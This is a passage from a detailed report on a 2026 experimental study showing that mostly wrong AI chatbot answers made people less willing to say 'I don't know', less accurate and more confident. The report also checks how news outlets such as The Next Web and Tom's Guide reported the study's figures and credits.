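# How the July 2026 Study on AI Advice and False Confidence Was Reported

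## The experiments behind the headlines

AI chatbots answer almost any question fluently and at once, whether or not the answer is right. In July 2026, Chiara Marcoccia (École Normale Supérieure), Walter Quattrociocchi (Sapienza University of Rome) and Valerio Capraro (University of Milano-Bicocca) posted a paper on whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI answer is available. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions on which the AI was usually wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They also got fewer questions right than people without it, and in the one experiment that measured confidence, they were far more confident in their answers.

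The Next Web covered the study on 19 July in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, and other technology outlets, IBM, the international press and an OECD database followed within days or weeks. Much of that coverage relies on a few percentages that come from different experiments, run under different conditions.

### Six questions about films

The researchers' main measure was judgment suspension, meaning that a person declines to commit to an answer. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" counted, and so did a blank box or random typing. A tentative guess did not, so "green?" was an answer. Two of the authors sorted the responses by hand under this rule and almost always agreed. (They had planned to check their sorting with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both proved unreliable at the task.)

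Every participant in every experiment got the same six questions about visual details in films. Three were about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The other three were about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated *Momo*, and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Few people are likely to have seen all six films, and those who have may not have noticed these details.

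In the first experiment, Study 1a, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and offered them £0.30. They randomly assigned each person to a baseline group, which answered without any AI, or an AI group, which had the option to submit each question to an AI tool. If a participant chose to do so, the survey software, Qualtrics, sent the question to a language model with an instruction to answer briefly, then displayed the reply. The participant could then type an answer that repeated or contradicted it. People in both groups could also decline to answer. Because the researchers randomized access to the AI, the experiment compares people who could use it with people who could not, and the AI group's averages include people who never used it.

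The model was Step 3.5 Flash, from the company StepFun. According to its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), it has 196 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers chose it because it was easy to embed in Qualtrics, and they never showed its name to participants. They looked for questions that were hard for people and likely to make the model hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word "hallucinations" for confident and plausible falsehoods. Step 3.5 Flash produced many of these, including a reply that said Monica Bellucci plays Monica and the car is an Alfa Romeo. The actress is Paola Cortellesi, and the car is a blue Toyota Aygo. In the 18 replies that the researchers stored for the later experiments, the model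 never abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

The researchers needed the AI's advice to be wrong so that they could interpret a drop in "I don't know" answers. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, a person who did not know the colour of the uniform could have asked it, typed in the reply, and stopped saying "I don't know" because they had just learned the answer. That would be sensible delegation, and nobody could tell it apart from a loss of caution. When the AI is usually wrong, people who give up "I don't know" end up with wrong answers, so the researchers argue that the drop cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

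This account seems right about the results but less well supported on the participants' reasons. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model answer wrongly. They also got no feedback on which answers were right, so they could spot the AI's errors only if they already knew something about the film. Someone whose usual chatbot is mostly right about films may have had reasonable grounds for trusting this one. The design therefore shows that deferring to the AI was a mistake, but not that participants could have known this.

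Psychologists already had names for similar behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it. Aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use a newer term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. People's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. Shaw and Nave measured accuracy and confidence, while Marcoccia and colleagues' main outcome was the prior decision of whether to answer at all.

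### Results without stakes

The later experiments used the same six questions. From Study 1b onward, participants saw stored replies, because a live model can be slow or fail under heavy load. For each question, the researchers kept three replies that Step 3.5 Flash had given in Study 1a, and the software picked one at random. Studies 2, 3 and 4 added stakes for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, so participants no longer chose whether to see it.

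The table shows average percentages of the six questions for participants without stakes. Accuracy is the share of the six questions that a participant got right, so an "I don't know" counts as not correct. The sample sizes cover all conditions.

| Study | Participants | What changed | Suspension, no AI | Suspension, AI | Accuracy, no AI | Accuracy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | AI optional, live replies | 35.7 | 6.4 | – | – |
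| 1b | 310 | Stored replies | 43.6 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | Stakes for half; confidence ratings | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 843 | Stakes shown at every question; no confidence ratings | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 853 | AI reply always on screen | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 |

Judgment suspension fell steeply in all five experiments, by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < .001 in each). It fell about as far in Study 4, where people got the advice without asking, as in Study 3, where they had to request it. The Study 4 result matters outside the laboratory because search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers to people who did not ask for them.

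The baseline varies much more between experiments than the AI column does. Without AI, people declined to answer 44% of questions in Study 1b but only 17% in Study 2. Study 2 was the only experiment in which participants had to rate their confidence after every item, and being asked "How confident are you about your answer?" may have encouraged them to give one. But the unpaid baseline groups in Studies 1b and 3 did essentially the same task and still differed by 12 percentage points, so differences between samples could account for a good part of the gap. The size of the fall with AI therefore depends heavily on the experiment, at 41 points in Study 1b and 16 in Study 2.

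It is also unclear why people in the baseline groups declined to answer. The measure combines people who weighed a question and concluded that they did not know with people who left a box blank to finish and collect their thirty pence. An AI reply gives both groups something to type. Some of the fall may therefore be a change in effort, with people copying an answer instead of skipping the question. The researchers list AI making it easier to commit to an answer as one of several possible mechanisms.

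The accuracy figures are harder to explain away. Averaged over Studies 2 to 4, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, or about 1.65 and 0.55 questions out of six. The gap is wider among questions people attempted. Dividing average accuracy by the average share of questions attempted gives about 33% to 41% for the baseline groups and 7% to 11% for the AI groups. Because the AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

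Only Study 2 measured confidence. Participants rated it from 0 to 100 after every question. Without stakes, the average was 29.6 in the baseline group and 75.9 in the AI group, about two and a half times as high. The baseline average includes ratings from people who had just declined to answer, which were presumably low, but they cannot explain much of the gap. Even if those ratings were all zero, the baseline group's average for the questions it did answer would be only about 36. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. The AI group was more confident than the baseline group but less accurate.

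### How far copying explains the accuracy

One can compare the 18 stored replies with the answers the researchers accepted as correct to check how close the participants came to simply repeating the AI. The arithmetic that follows is this report's, not the researchers'.

| Question | The three stored replies | Accepted answers | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the ship's bow | Boar; crocodile; wolf | Sea monster, griffin, dragon, bird | None |
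| Agatha's hairstyle | Finger waves; braided buns at the sides; loose waves | Crown braid, or any braid around the head | None |
| Team uniform | Blue; yellow with black; white with dark blue | White and red, white, red | One in part |
| Monica's vehicle | Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; Fiat 600 | Toyota Aygo, a Toyota, an old car, a car | None |
| Turtle's colour | Grey; yellow with black; green | Green, brown, blue | One |
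| Asenath's pet | Monkey; falcon; dove | Cat | None |

The green turtle is acceptable outright. The white uniform with dark blue trim is right about the white and wrong about the trim, so a participant who typed "white" would score and one who typed "white and blue" might not. Each reply had a one in three chance of appearing. Someone who copied everything would thus earn a third of a point on average for the turtle and anything from zero to a third of a point for the uniform. Out of six questions that makes

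(1/3) ÷ 6 ≈ 5.6% at the low end, and (2/3) ÷ 6 ≈ 11.1% at the high end.

The AI groups without stakes scored 10.0%, 10.5% and 7.2%, all within the range for pure copying. The range needs a small correction for Study 2, where participants asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions and answered the rest unaided. If they did as well on those as the baseline group did, the range rises to about 8% to 13%, which still includes the observed 10%. These results don't prove that everyone copied, because a mixture of copiers, guessers and a few people who knew the films could produce the same average. But they show little sign that, without money at stake, people's own knowledge added much to what the AI gave them.

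The list of accepted answers is also rather generous. Both "a car" and "an old car" count as correct for Monica's vehicle, which helps the baseline group more than the AI group. A person with no idea about the film might guess "a car" and score, while a person who asked the AI would see "Fiat 500", type it in and get nothing. Green is also an easy guess for a turtle's color, as a cat is for a pet. Some of the correct answers that the AI displaced were therefore probably vague or lucky guesses, so the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% slightly overstates the loss of real knowledge, though the averages can't show by how much.

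### What money changed

The payment rule makes the value of "I don't know" easy to state. If a person's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

$0.10 × *p* − $0.10 × (1 − *p*) = $0.20 × *p* − $0.10,

and declining earns nothing. Answering pays only when *p* is above one half. Few participants in any group can have been in that position on most of the six questions, so a group that knew its own limits would have declined often.

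Participants with access to AI advice answered more accurately when they had something at stake. Their accuracy rose from 10.0% to 17.3% in Study 2, from 10.5% to 16.0% in Study 3 and from 7.2% to 14.3% in Study 4. In Study 2, they also asked for advice on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4). With stakes, accuracy in all three studies was above the 11% that participants could have reached by only copying the AI, which fits the researchers' reading that people with something to lose overrode it more often. Study 4 is the clearest case, because the advice was on screen at every question and participants could only do better by disregarding it.

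Money made less difference to accuracy for people without AI. Their accuracy rose from 27.6% to 33.4% in Study 2 and hardly changed in Studies 3 and 4. One summary sentence in the paper mistakenly places the gain where AI was unavailable, which the figures clearly contradict. Even with money at stake, the AI groups were much less accurate than the baseline groups.

When money was at stake, participants with AI declined to answer 1.8% of questions in Study 2, 7.8% in Study 3 and 7.1% in Study 4, compared with 21%, 41% and 39% for participants without AI under the same payment rule. Based on the published averages, a typical participant would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 to 7 cents without it. A participant who left every answer blank would have lost nothing.

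Confidence ratings in Study 2 may explain why people kept answering. With stakes, the AI group's average confidence was 73.5, hardly lower than without them. If participants meant that as roughly a 73.5% chance of being right, answering would have seemed a good bet, since the chance was well above one half. They would then have been applying the payment rule correctly to a badly mistaken estimate. This is a guess about what a 0–100 rating means to people, and an average doesn't show how individual ratings varied, but it would explain why paying for accuracy helped so little with suspension.

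Marcoccia and colleagues interpret the stakes results to mean that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so. The improvement under stakes supports the claim about ability, because people did better when paid. But the improvement was partial, and the remaining gap could reflect either unwillingness or trust in the AI.

### A prediction that failed

The researchers preregistered Studies 2, 3 and 4, filing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collected the data. They predicted that having money at stake would make people without AI more willing to suspend judgment by saying "I don't know", and that this effect would be smaller for people with AI.

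The test was a linear regression with terms for AI, stakes and the interaction between them. The interaction is the effect of stakes with AI minus their effect without it. In Study 3, stakes raised suspension by 6.2 percentage points with AI and by 8.9 points without it, an interaction of about −2.8 (the small mismatch is due to rounding). The predicted interaction was clearly negative. The estimates were −3.4 points in Study 2, −2.8 in Study 3 and +1.2 in Study 4, and none differed reliably from zero (p = .31, .51 and .78). The researchers state plainly that the prediction failed in all three studies.

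Stakes may still work less well with AI, even though the studies failed to show it. In the baseline groups, stakes raised suspension by only 3.8, 8.9 and 4.8 points. If AI had eliminated that effect, the interaction would have been −3.8, −8.9 and −4.8 points, and the standard errors of the estimates were 3.4, 4.2 and 4.3 points. Even complete blunting would therefore probably have gone undetected in two of the three studies. A second preregistered prediction, that stakes would increase suspension among people without AI, found clear support only in Study 3. The small payments barely affected how often people declined, so there was little effect for AI to blunt.

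### The researchers' own reservations

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. They contrast this with older research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own view toward an adviser's. The contrast is striking but somewhat loose, because a person with no idea what is on the bow of a pirate ship has no initial view to hold on to. The researchers leave the mechanism open, and their experiments do not separate the possible explanations. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit once they have something to type, or the fluency of the reply may mask the feeling of not knowing that would otherwise make them pause.

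The researchers name several limits, including that all five studies asked only about visual details in films, a kind of question they chose because it reliably makes models hallucinate. They see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, since their explanation depends on how available and fluent an answer is, not on its subject. They add that the effect held for both widely seen and obscure films. Their expectation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it on any other subject.

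The researchers consider the AI's reliability the main open question. Their AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. They also want the experiment repeated where a mistake has more serious consequences than losing a few cents.

Two reservations remain about the stakes results. The researchers did not record whether participants who overrode the AI had looked the answer up online or asked another model, so some of the accuracy gained by paying participants may have come from those sources rather than from memory or judgment. Ten cents a question is also a modest incentive, and larger sums or a reputation to protect might bring judgment suspension closer to its level without AI.

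## The Next Web: three results in one headline

On 19 July 2026 The Next Web ran Ana Maria Constantin's four-paragraph article on the study. (Her byline appears in Birchtree's *Validate those AI answers, people*, a blog post that quotes the opening.) The headline gives two results, that AI advice made people "three times less accurate" and "twice as confident". The line under it adds a third, the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, and the claim that monetary incentives "barely helped". These numbers come from different experiments, though most readers would assume they came from one group of people. Combining them gives wrong answers to some natural questions about the study.

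Constantin describes the design well. She explains that the researchers picked a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so that nobody could attribute the results to sensible delegation. The word "made" in the headline is also fair, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the AI.

But the headline doesn't mention that the advice was mostly wrong, and the accuracy result depends on that. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Constantin also cites, people's accuracy rose when the chatbot was right. Someone who reads only the headline could conclude that AI advice generally makes people less accurate. The study can't support that conclusion, because the researchers looked for questions the AI would get wrong.

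Constantin also writes that they used questions "where AI models typically fail". This is true of Step 3.5 Flash but not of the leading models. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) includes the replies that three commercial chatbots gave to the same six questions on 9 July. By the paper's list of accepted answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three, and on the pirate ship question it replied that the figurehead varies from album to album. All three failed the question about Monica's car.

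### Where Capraro's quotes came from

Constantin quotes Capraro twice. In one quote, Capraro says that people with AI did far worse, with accuracy at "only one third" of its usual level, yet were "twice as confident". In the other, he says that "for humans, the capacity to say 'I don't know' is very important", because it means recognising the limits of our knowledge. Neither quote is in the paper, and Constantin does not say where or to whom Capraro made the remarks.

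Both quotes probably come from The Register, a technology news site that published an article on the same day. TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important* uses one as its headline and credits The Register. A social media post, *Using #AI makes people less likely to be correct*, links to The Register's article and ends with a near-copy of the other. The link shows the date and the words "using AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know something", which are closer to the study's main finding than Constantin's headline is.

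Capraro may instead have sent the same comments to several outlets. Either way, the phrase "twice as confident" comes from one researcher's remark, so its appearance in several places is not independent confirmation. Constantin may also not have been the first to combine the percentages. Between them, TechRadar and the social media post repeat all three main pairs, and both point to The Register.

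### Tracing the percentages

The table matches each pair of numbers in the article to the closest results in the paper. The 15.9% in the last row is a simple average across three experiments, and the researchers do not report this average.

| In the article | In the paper | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" falls from 44% to 3% | 43.6% to 2.6% | Study 1b |
| Accuracy falls from 27% to 9% | 27.5% to 9.2% | Studies 2 to 4 combined, without stakes |
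| Confidence rises from 30% to 76% | 29.6 to 75.9 on a 0–100 scale | Study 2, without stakes |
| With incentives, "I don't know" rises from 3% to 8% | 2.6% and 7.8% | Study 1b without stakes, Study 3 with stakes |
| With incentives, accuracy rises from 9% to 16% | 9.2% to 15.9% | Studies 2 to 4 combined |

The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% is the largest in the five experiments. The simple average across all five, without stakes, is a fall from 33% to 3%. The 3% for people with AI is therefore typical, but the 44% for people without it is unusually high. The confidence figures come from Study 2, which had the smallest fall in "I don't know" answers.

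Study 2 was also the only experiment to report all three measures, so a headline based on it could use numbers that all describe the same people. Without stakes, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%, accuracy fell from 28% to 10%, and average confidence rose from 30 to 76. This is the same pattern Constantin reports, but "I don't know" answers fell by 16 percentage points instead of 41.

Constantin's claim that incentives raised "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8% appears to combine figures from two experiments. The 3% matches Study 1b, which had no stakes condition, and the 8% matches the paid AI group in Study 3. With incentives, the share rose from 1.7% to 7.8% in Study 3, from 1.2% to 7.1% in Study 4, and from 1.4% to 1.8% in Study 2. The five-point rise Constantin reported is therefore slightly smaller than the rises in Studies 3 and 4 and much larger than the one in Study 2.

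She then compares the 8% with the 44% from Study 1b, where nobody had money at stake. A fairer comparison is with the group in Study 3 that was paid but had no AI, which declined to answer 41% of the questions. Her conclusion that the AI group remained far below the baseline holds with either comparison.

### "Twice as confident"

The headline's "twice as confident" understates the rise reported in the article, from 29.6 to 75.9, which is about 2.6 times as high. *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an OECD database entry with the same date, more accurately states that confidence "more than doubled".

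The understatement began in the researchers' own abstract, where Marcoccia and colleagues write that confidence "nearly doubled". In their discussion, they write that it was "roughly two and a half times as high". The first description fits participants with stakes in Study 2, whose average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. The larger ratio applies to participants without stakes.

But the same sentence of the abstract also states that people with AI were right "about a third as often", which is true only when no money was at stake. With money at stake, they were right a little more than half as often. Capraro's quote and Constantin's headline have the same mismatch. A consistent headline could have been "a third as accurate and two and a half times as confident", for people with no money at stake, or "about half as accurate and twice as confident", for people with money at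 stake.

A ratio of two confidence ratings is also hard to interpret. Comparing confidence with accuracy is more informative, if one treats a rating of 30 as meaning roughly a 30% chance of being right. In Study 2, people without AI or stakes had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, a gap of 2 points. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10.0% right, a gap of 66 points. The small gap in the first group doesn't prove that individuals judged themselves well, because overconfident and underconfident people can cancel out in an average. But the gap in the second group is so large that many people in it must have been badly overconfident.

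### Counting only the questions people answered

The accuracy figures count "I don't know" as not correct. How often a person is right when they do answer matters more to someone who has to rely on what that person says.

Constantin's figures suggest a way to work this out, but it gives the wrong result. If people without AI declined 44% of the questions and got 27% right, they were right on 27 of the 56 questions in every hundred that they answered, or 48%. That calculation divides accuracy from Studies 2 to 4 by an answering rate from Study 1b. In Studies 2 to 4 themselves, people without AI or stakes declined 17.3%, 31.7% and 34.5% of the questions, an average of 27.8%. They therefore answered 72.2%, and

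27.5 ÷ 72.2 ≈ 38%.

People with AI declined an average of 1.4% and answered 98.6%, so for them the result is

9.2 ÷ 98.6 ≈ 9%.

The next table extends the calculation to participants with stakes. The first three columns of numbers are per hundred questions, averaged over Studies 2 to 4. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right among those answered |
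|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8 | 27.5 | 44.7 | 38% |
| AI, no stakes | 1.4 | 9.2 | 89.3 | 9% |
| No AI, stakes | 33.7 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 44% |
| AI, stakes | 5.6 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 17% |

Without stakes, the share of answers that were right fell from 38% without AI to 9% with it, a factor of about four, compared with three in the headline. The two figures are consistent because the headline compares the two groups on the same questions, while the fall from 38% to 9% also reflects which questions people answered. People without AI could choose, and presumably skipped the questions they knew least about, while people with AI answered nearly everything. The larger fall therefore better describes how far a listener could trust their answers.

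Wrong answers doubled, from about 45 to 89 per hundred questions. About 26 of the extra wrong answers correspond to the fall in "I don't know" responses and 18 to the fall in right answers, so most of the increase came from questions that people would otherwise not have answered.

The smaller part relates to Constantin's statement that some participants would have been right on their own but asked the AI and answered wrongly. This is almost certainly true, though nobody can identify them, because each person took part either with AI or without it. If anything, 18 is a low estimate of the right answers lost per hundred questions, since the AI must also have supplied a few that people would not have found themselves.

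### Whether money "barely helped"

The verdict on incentives is fair for "I don't know" answers. Stakes raised their share from 1.4% to 5.6% on average with AI, and from 27.8% to 33.7% without it, so the gap between the groups widened slightly.

"Barely" is too strong to describe the change in accuracy. Participants with AI got 9.2% of the questions right without stakes and 15.9% with them, an improvement of nearly three quarters. The gap between them and people without AI shrank from 18 percentage points to 13. Most of the gap remained, and participants with AI and stakes still got about 79 of every hundred questions wrong. Constantin's wording in the body of the article, that incentives "helped, but not much", is therefore much better than the line under the headline.

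The stronger wording also obscures the researchers' interpretation that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. They add that the AI's influence is strong enough to persist despite small incentives. Constantin reports evidence for both points but doesn't mention the distinction between willingness and capacity, or that the payment was ten cents a question. A reader who learns only that money "barely helped" could reasonably think that people with access to an AI are unable to do better, which is close to the opposite of the researchers' conclusion about capacity.

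### Cognitive surrender

Constantin writes that Wharton researchers coined the term "cognitive surrender" earlier in 2026 "to describe the same phenomenon". The researchers are Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised dividing thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the theory to managers in May and claimed that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

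Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. In surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer without evaluating it. Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender always irrational, because deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best choice.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in this test has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

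In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question. The researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one for each question, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot group's average confidence at the end was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, and it did not reliably fall as the number of wrong replies rose.

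Constantin reports that people accepted incorrect AI answers "80% of the time". The figure is 79.8%, but it covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those questions. The 80% is also at the high end of Shaw and Nave's results. Across all their experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time.

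In both studies, people with access to a wrong AI became less accurate and more confident, and it is useful to see this with logic puzzles as well as film trivia. Marcoccia and colleagues call cognitive surrender the idea closest to their concern. But "the same phenomenon" is too strong, because Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. They could detect people swapping a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but not people answering when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Constantin partly corrects herself three sentences later, when she writes that the new study shows AI suppressing people's recognition of what they do not know.

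People often get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because they think they know the answer, while someone who has never seen *Momo* usually knows they don't know the colour of the turtle. This may help explain why AI raised average confidence by 12 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people given such puzzles were already fairly confident without help, and by 46 in Study 2 of the film research. The comparison is rough because Shaw and Nave asked for one overall confidence rating, while the film researchers asked for one after each question.

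Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives another reason to doubt that incentives barely help. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither bonuses nor feedback. The feedback may explain much of the difference, since it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes, which people in the film study had no chance to do. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

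### Google's AI search and children

The last paragraph of Constantin's article moves from the experiments to Capraro's worry that children are growing up with AI before they have developed critical thinking skills. Constantin connects this to Google's AI search, which she says "replaced links with confident AI-generated summaries", and adds that Common Sense Media had that week called the design an "unacceptable risk" for students.

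Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, announced that rating on 15 July. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15. They found that Google's AI answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and validated disordered eating. The AI also completed all 180 homework assignments they tried, and gave substantially different answers to more than four in ten history questions when the researchers repeated a search. Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's AI assessments, complained that the product "gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones". This complaint is the closest link to the film study, but it is the last of five in his statement, and much of the rating concerns children in crisis.

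"Replaced links" is also an exaggeration. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, the summaries appear above the standard results, users can scroll past them but can't turn them off, and the chatbot-like AI Mode is optional. Constantin also leaves out Google's response that the testing was "narrow and ambiguous", which her own outlet, The Next Web, covered in *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"*.

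Study 4, in which the AI's reply appeared without anyone asking for it, would have been a better basis for the comparison with Google, but Constantin does not mention it.

Capraro's worry about children is reasonable, since children often have less of the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. According to Common Sense Media, 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI summaries in search results. But the researchers recruited their participants through Prolific, which accepts only adults. Common Sense Media used searches to test what Google's product shows to children, and these did not measure what children then believe.

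Constantin ends by suggesting that people are learning from AI products never to say "I don't know". The experiments did not test this. Each participant answered six questions in one sitting, and the researchers did not check how anyone behaved afterwards. To find out whether using AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know, the researchers would need to let people use it for a while, take it away, and see whether they admit it as often as before.

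## Tom's Guide: a writer tests ChatGPT on herself

Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, tried a version of the study on herself. In *I put ChatGPT to the test*, she writes that she uses ChatGPT all the time and wanted to see whether she had fallen into the habit the researchers found.

She picked questions she expected to be difficult or easy to confuse, about obscure films, older technology, historical details and images. She also made one up, about greeting cards made of cockroaches. For each question, she guessed from memory, asked ChatGPT, and compared both answers with reliable sources.

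Whenever ChatGPT answered confidently, the writer began to doubt herself, even when her guess turned out to be right. At one point she questioned a childhood memory and thought, "Well, ChatGPT probably knows better." She now recommends reading original sources instead of trusting the AI's summary, confirming statistics with a separate search engine, and checking quotations, dates and names against primary references.

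### Her account of the study

Caswell tells readers early on that the researchers deliberately used questions the AI was likely to get wrong, a detail The Next Web's headline left out. But she credits the work to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, a mistake she would have caught by following her own advice about checking names. The first page of the paper shows that none of its three authors works at either.

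Caswell's statement that participants' accuracy "stagnated" is a more serious error, because accuracy fell by two thirds when there were no stakes. It would have stagnated if the AI had only given people false answers to questions they couldn't already answer. It fell because the AI also replaced right answers with wrong ones, which is what Caswell felt starting to happen to her.

She also gets some smaller details wrong. She writes that people without AI admitted ignorance "nearly half the time", which fits Study 1b but not the five experiments as a whole. She lists answering alone, asking the AI and saying "I don't know" as three alternatives, but people who asked the AI could still decline to answer afterwards. She reports that the researchers blame automation bias, which she describes as trusting a computer because it sounds confident. Marcoccia and colleagues discuss automation bias,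 mainly to interpret the effect of stakes, but they leave the mechanism open. They also never varied how confident the AI sounded, so they could not have shown that its tone was the cause.

A copy of the article from 21 July 2026 contains the wrong credit and the word "stagnated", with no correction notice. It is unclear whether Tom's Guide corrected either one later.

### Where the wrong credit may have come from

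Caswell may have confused the study with an earlier one that did come from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work. They described 936 real tasks and reported whether they had thought critically about each one, and whether the AI had made that thinking take more or less effort. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

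The survey has little in common with the film experiments. Lee and colleagues relied on what people said about their own thinking. They did not assign anyone to use AI or go without it, ask questions with right answers, or give participants deliberately bad advice.

Press coverage made the survey and the July 2026 paper look more alike. The science news site ZME Science introduced the survey as a study "from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research" and wrote that AI makes workers "feel more confident in their decisions". The survey can't show that, because the researchers used confidence to predict critical thinking and did not compare people's confidence with and without AI. But a reader who remembered the survey as "less thinking, more confidence" could easily mistake the July 2026 paper for it. The paper also cites the survey in its introduction.

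This explanation is an inference, since Caswell doesn't mention the survey. Other sources are possible. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research on how badly chatbots judge their own answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) is closer in substance to the film study. Rintel and Tankelevitch work at Microsoft Research and also helped to write the survey. Participants planned events such as a camping trip, and in the second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. The advice raised people's confidence both in themselves and in the AI. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step. The survey still seems the most likely source, because its authors come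 from exactly the two institutions that Caswell names.

### How her test differs from the experiments

Caswell began every question with a guess, so she couldn't say "I don't know", which was the behaviour the study was mainly about. In the experiments, people answered each question once, after seeing any advice they were given, so nobody knows what they would have said beforehand.

She also doesn't say whether she would have dropped the correct guesses she doubted. She doesn't report how many questions she asked or how often she and ChatGPT were right, so her doubts are hard to judge. ChatGPT-5.5 got most of the film questions right, so a person who is unsure about film trivia might do well to defer to it. Caswell was struck by her doubts about guesses that proved correct, but some of her other doubts may have saved her from mistakes. Her test also had no comparison group, and a confident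 friend might have unsettled her just as much.

The cockroach question instead tests only whether ChatGPT will go along with a false premise. Caswell invented it, so she had nothing to guess. The text of the article doesn't say how ChatGPT replied. In *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, Caswell had already tried a made-up idiom on several chatbots, and only one said it was fake.

Caswell's self-doubt only partly matches the behaviour the researchers described, although she writes that it is the same. They found that access to AI raised people's confidence in their final answers, whereas Caswell lost confidence in the answer she already had. Both can happen to the same person, if she doubts her own guess and then trusts the answer that replaces it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice that conflicts with a person's tentative view normally lowers confidence and should,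 if anything, make the person more inclined to withhold an answer, but their participants did the opposite. Caswell had the normal reaction, and she doesn't describe going on to trust the AI's answer.

Even so, Caswell describes what it is like when a correct guess starts to look wrong beside a fluent reply, which the paper's group averages can't show. Her account isn't evidence of how common the experience is, but many readers will probably recognise it.

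### Does guessing first protect judgment?

Caswell's habit of guessing first may have made her harder to mislead than the participants were. In the usual experiment on advice-taking, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

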